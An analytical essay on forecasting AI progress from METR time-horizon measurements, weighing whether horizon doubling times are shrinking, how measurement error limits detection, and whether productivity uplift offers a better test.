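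The AI Futures Project notes that changes in the inputs to AI progress can also bend the horizon trend in calendar time, so even a perfect measurement of the bend wouldn't be enough to determine d. If d = 1, explaining the whole speedup would require effective compute to have grown 2.2 times as fast since 2024 as it did on average since 2019. Testing d therefore requires good estimates of both effective compute and horizons, and errors in either can look like a change in difficulty.

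### The first fourteen months

A simple test on new data starts from Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. Fourteen months later, in May 2026, the curve with r = 0.9 gives 2.9 hours, and a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives 2.2 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

That reading is closer to the shrinking curve, but it is weak evidence. METR says its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. If a factor of two is the 95% range, this reading is about 1.7 times as likely on the shrinking curve as on the constant one. Someone who started at even odds would then give the shrinking curve a probability of about 62%. Naam's figure of four hours for the same model would raise that to 75%.

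Even this overstates the case, because it compares the shrinking curve with only one constant doubling time. A curve with a constant doubling time of 3.9 months passes exactly through the measured point. That doubling time is well inside Lifland and Jurkovic's range of 2.5 to 9 months for the first doubling, and slightly longer than the 3.5 months they estimated from data since 2024. The result is better evidence that horizons doubled faster than every 4.5 months than that the doubling time was shrinking.

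The starting and ending horizons in the test also come from different versions of METR's suite. METR notes that comparisons between models have somewhat smaller errors than the horizons themselves because the models' results are correlated, but this correlation helps less when the tasks have changed. The 15-minute figure also predates the March 2026 fix. According to METR, the mistake had generally lowered 80% horizons, especially for earlier models. If the true starting horizon was 18 minutes, the two curves give 3.5 and 2.6 hours for May 2026, and the measurement falls between them.

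The choice of curve for the success rates matters even more at the 80% level. METR found that reasonable alternative curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%, while the two forecasts differ by only a third.

Dates add another error because METR's chart plots each AI at its release date, and companies release their best models at irregular intervals. Around month 14, the shrinking curve rises by about 25% a month, so dating the measurement a month earlier would matter almost as much as switching to the other curve.

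The test also can't distinguish a blow-up in 2029 from one in 2045. With the same first doubling, a blow-up at the start of 2045 requires each doubling to be 1.9% shorter than the last. That curve gives a horizon of 2 hours and 16 minutes for May 2026, six minutes longer than the horizon with a constant doubling time.

### When the forecasts separate

If a measurement can be off by a factor of two in either direction, it can clearly separate two forecasts only once they are about fourfold apart, because a single reading can be within a factor of two of both closer forecasts. The table shows the 80% horizon on the curve with shrinking doubling times and on curves with constant doubling times of 4.5 months (the original) and 3.9 months (which matches the May 2026 measurement).

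| End of period | Months from start | r = 0.9 | Constant 4.5 months | Constant 3.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 14 | 2.9 hours | 2.2 hours | 3.1 hours |
| September 2026 | 18 | 7.2 hours | 4.0 hours | 6.4 hours |
| December 2026 | 21 | 16 hours | 6.4 hours | 11 hours |
| Mid-April 2027 | 24.5 | 44 hours | 11 hours | 20 hours |
| July 2027 | 28 | 151 hours | 19 hours | 38 hours |

After about 24 months, the curve with a shrinking doubling time predicts a horizon of 44 hours, four times the 11 hours predicted by the original constant-doubling curve. A 44-hour horizon is too long for Time Horizon 1.1 to measure. If the comparison is instead with the constant doubling time that fits the May result, the fourfold gap takes about 28 months to appear, and both predicted horizons are then longer than METR's longest tasks.

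METR's stated limit of 16 hours comes sooner. The shrinking curve reaches it around the end of 2026, when the curve is only about 2.5 times higher than the original constant one. In June, METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and warned that the figures weren't robust either.

An 80% horizon can remain measurable after the 50% horizon has passed the limit. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was about 16 hours when its 80% horizon was only 3.1 hours, so the 80% horizon could double more than twice before reaching the same limit. But 80% horizons depend more on the choice of success curve, so a forecaster should apply the same fitting method to every model in the comparison and check whether another method changes the shape of the trend.

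METR's November 2026 chart uses longer tasks and starts a new series. To use it for this test, METR would need to run older AIs on the new tasks too, because otherwise a jump at the changeover could come from the change in tasks. The longer tasks might also be unusually hard or easy for their length. Nguyen and Fithian suggest also plotting each AI's underlying ability, a score estimated from which tasks it passes. On the old suite, these scores, once rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's horizons. If future horizons bend upward while the ability scores stay on a straight line, the bend probably comes from how human time relates to difficulty on the new tasks.

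### How early anyone could tell

Better measurements wouldn't remove all the uncertainty, because progress comes at irregular times. Li and colleagues study this in a model of self-improving software. Improvements arrive one at a time after random waits, and the average wait gets shorter as the software gets better. In their example, each doubling takes on average about 76% as long as the last, starting from a pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months.

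They also set up a detection problem that is as easy as they can make it. An observer knows when every improvement arrived, the initial pace of progress, and exactly how fast progress accelerates if it does. The observer only has to decide whether progress is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The table shows their results in months.

| Size of each improvement | Average blow-up | 5% to 95% range | Average time until the observer can tell | Average time left |
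|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If progress comes in many small steps, the random waits average out, and the observer can tell early that a blow-up is coming. If it comes in a few large jumps, the blow-up date is very uncertain, and the observer finds out just before it happens. Li and colleagues stress that these aren't forecasts and that nobody has a direct measure of how large the improvements are.

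Their calculation carries over to horizons if each doubling is a single improvement with a random wait of this kind. The average total time is then T0/(1 − r), the same as in the closed formula, and its standard deviation is √((1 − r)/(1 + r)) times that average. For r = 0.9 and T0 = 4.5 months, the blow-up comes after 45 months on average, with a standard deviation of about 10 months. The standard deviation remains 23% of the average time left as the blow-up gets closer. When the horizon reaches ten working years, about 8 months are left on average, with a standard deviation of almost two months.

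Detection is slower than in their example because r = 0.9 is a gentler acceleration than 0.76. By their approximate formula, the observer would need about 15 doublings. Starting from 15 minutes, the horizon would grow to about four working years in 36 months, leaving nine months before the forecast reaches infinity. If each improvement raises the horizon by only 10%, the observer needs about seven and a half doublings, which take a little over 24 months and bring the horizon to 45 hours. This happens to be about when the fourfold gap appears in the earlier test. With 1% improvements, 14 months would be enough.

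Real observers are in a much worse position because METR sees a new leading model every few months, not every improvement, and measures each one with a large error. It also doesn't know the initial pace exactly, and Li and colleagues estimate, but don't prove, that this alone requires about 1.6 times as many observations. If the size of the acceleration is also unknown, no fixed number of observations is enough to detect every possible value. A shrink factor such as 0.999 is almost indistinguishable from 1 over any short record, so data can rule out fast shrinking but can never rule out all shrinking.

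When the shrink factor is uncertain, the average wait until the blow-up can be infinite. Suppose a forecaster thinks α is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20%, with T0 fixed at 4.5 months. The median blow-up is 45 months away, and there is a 19% chance that it is more than ten years away, but the average wait is infinite because values of α close to zero, though unlikely, give such distant dates that they dominate the average. Li and colleagues prove that the expected wait in their model is also infinite, even if a blow-up is certain, as long as growth rates arbitrarily close to ordinary exponential remain possible. A forecaster who is unsure about r should therefore report the median and the range, since the average is not useful.

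The model leaves out computing and data, and it assumes that improvements are independent and never make things worse. A burst of spending could shorten several doublings in a row without any lasting acceleration. The detection limits also apply only to an observer who has nothing but the dates of the improvements, so other kinds of evidence could help.

### Using productivity instead

Lifland's preferred alternative is uplift, the increase in how much people get done when they use AI. On AXRP, he said he hoped a future version of the model could rely much more heavily on uplift to estimate how capable an automated coder has to be.

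Uplift could be used to test d because it gives a separate estimate of how far away full automation is. In Kwa's model, uplift minus 1 grows as a power of effective compute. This quantity grew from 0.25 to 0.8 in a year, based on Kwa's 20% automation at the start of that year (an uplift of 1.25) and the AI Futures team's corrected uplift of 1.8 at the end. It has to reach 19 for AI to do 95% of the work, which would take another 2.7 years of progress at the same pace.

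Going from an 80% horizon of one hour to Lifland's 125 years takes 17.9 doublings. With a first doubling of 3.9 months, the horizon trend implies that this takes 2.8 years of progress if d is 0.9 and 5.8 years if d is 1. The uplift estimate therefore favors 0.9.

But these inputs are mostly guesses. With the team's earlier uplift figure of 1.6, the calculation gives 3.9 years instead of 2.7, which is about 40% of the way from the prediction for d = 0.9 to the one for d = 1. Nobody measured the 20% either. A forecaster could also keep d at 1 and match the 2.7 years by requiring a much shorter horizon than 125 years. Uplift can show that d = 1 and the 125-year requirement are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. Its main advantage may be that a forecaster who trusts it doesn't need d, since it gives a direct estimate of the remaining effective compute.

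Measuring uplift is also getting harder as AI becomes more useful. The cleanest method is to have people do some of their work without AI and compare the results, but few will now agree to that. Those who agree probably gain less from AI than those who refuse, which would make the measured uplift too low. The error would grow as more people refused, so a real acceleration could look like steady growth.

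Lifland found this discouraging because he had expected trends to become easier to extend as AI got closer to full automation. When he spoke, METR's suite was nearly saturated, and people were giving up on building new benchmarks because hard enough tasks are so difficult to make. METR's longer tasks have since eased the saturation.
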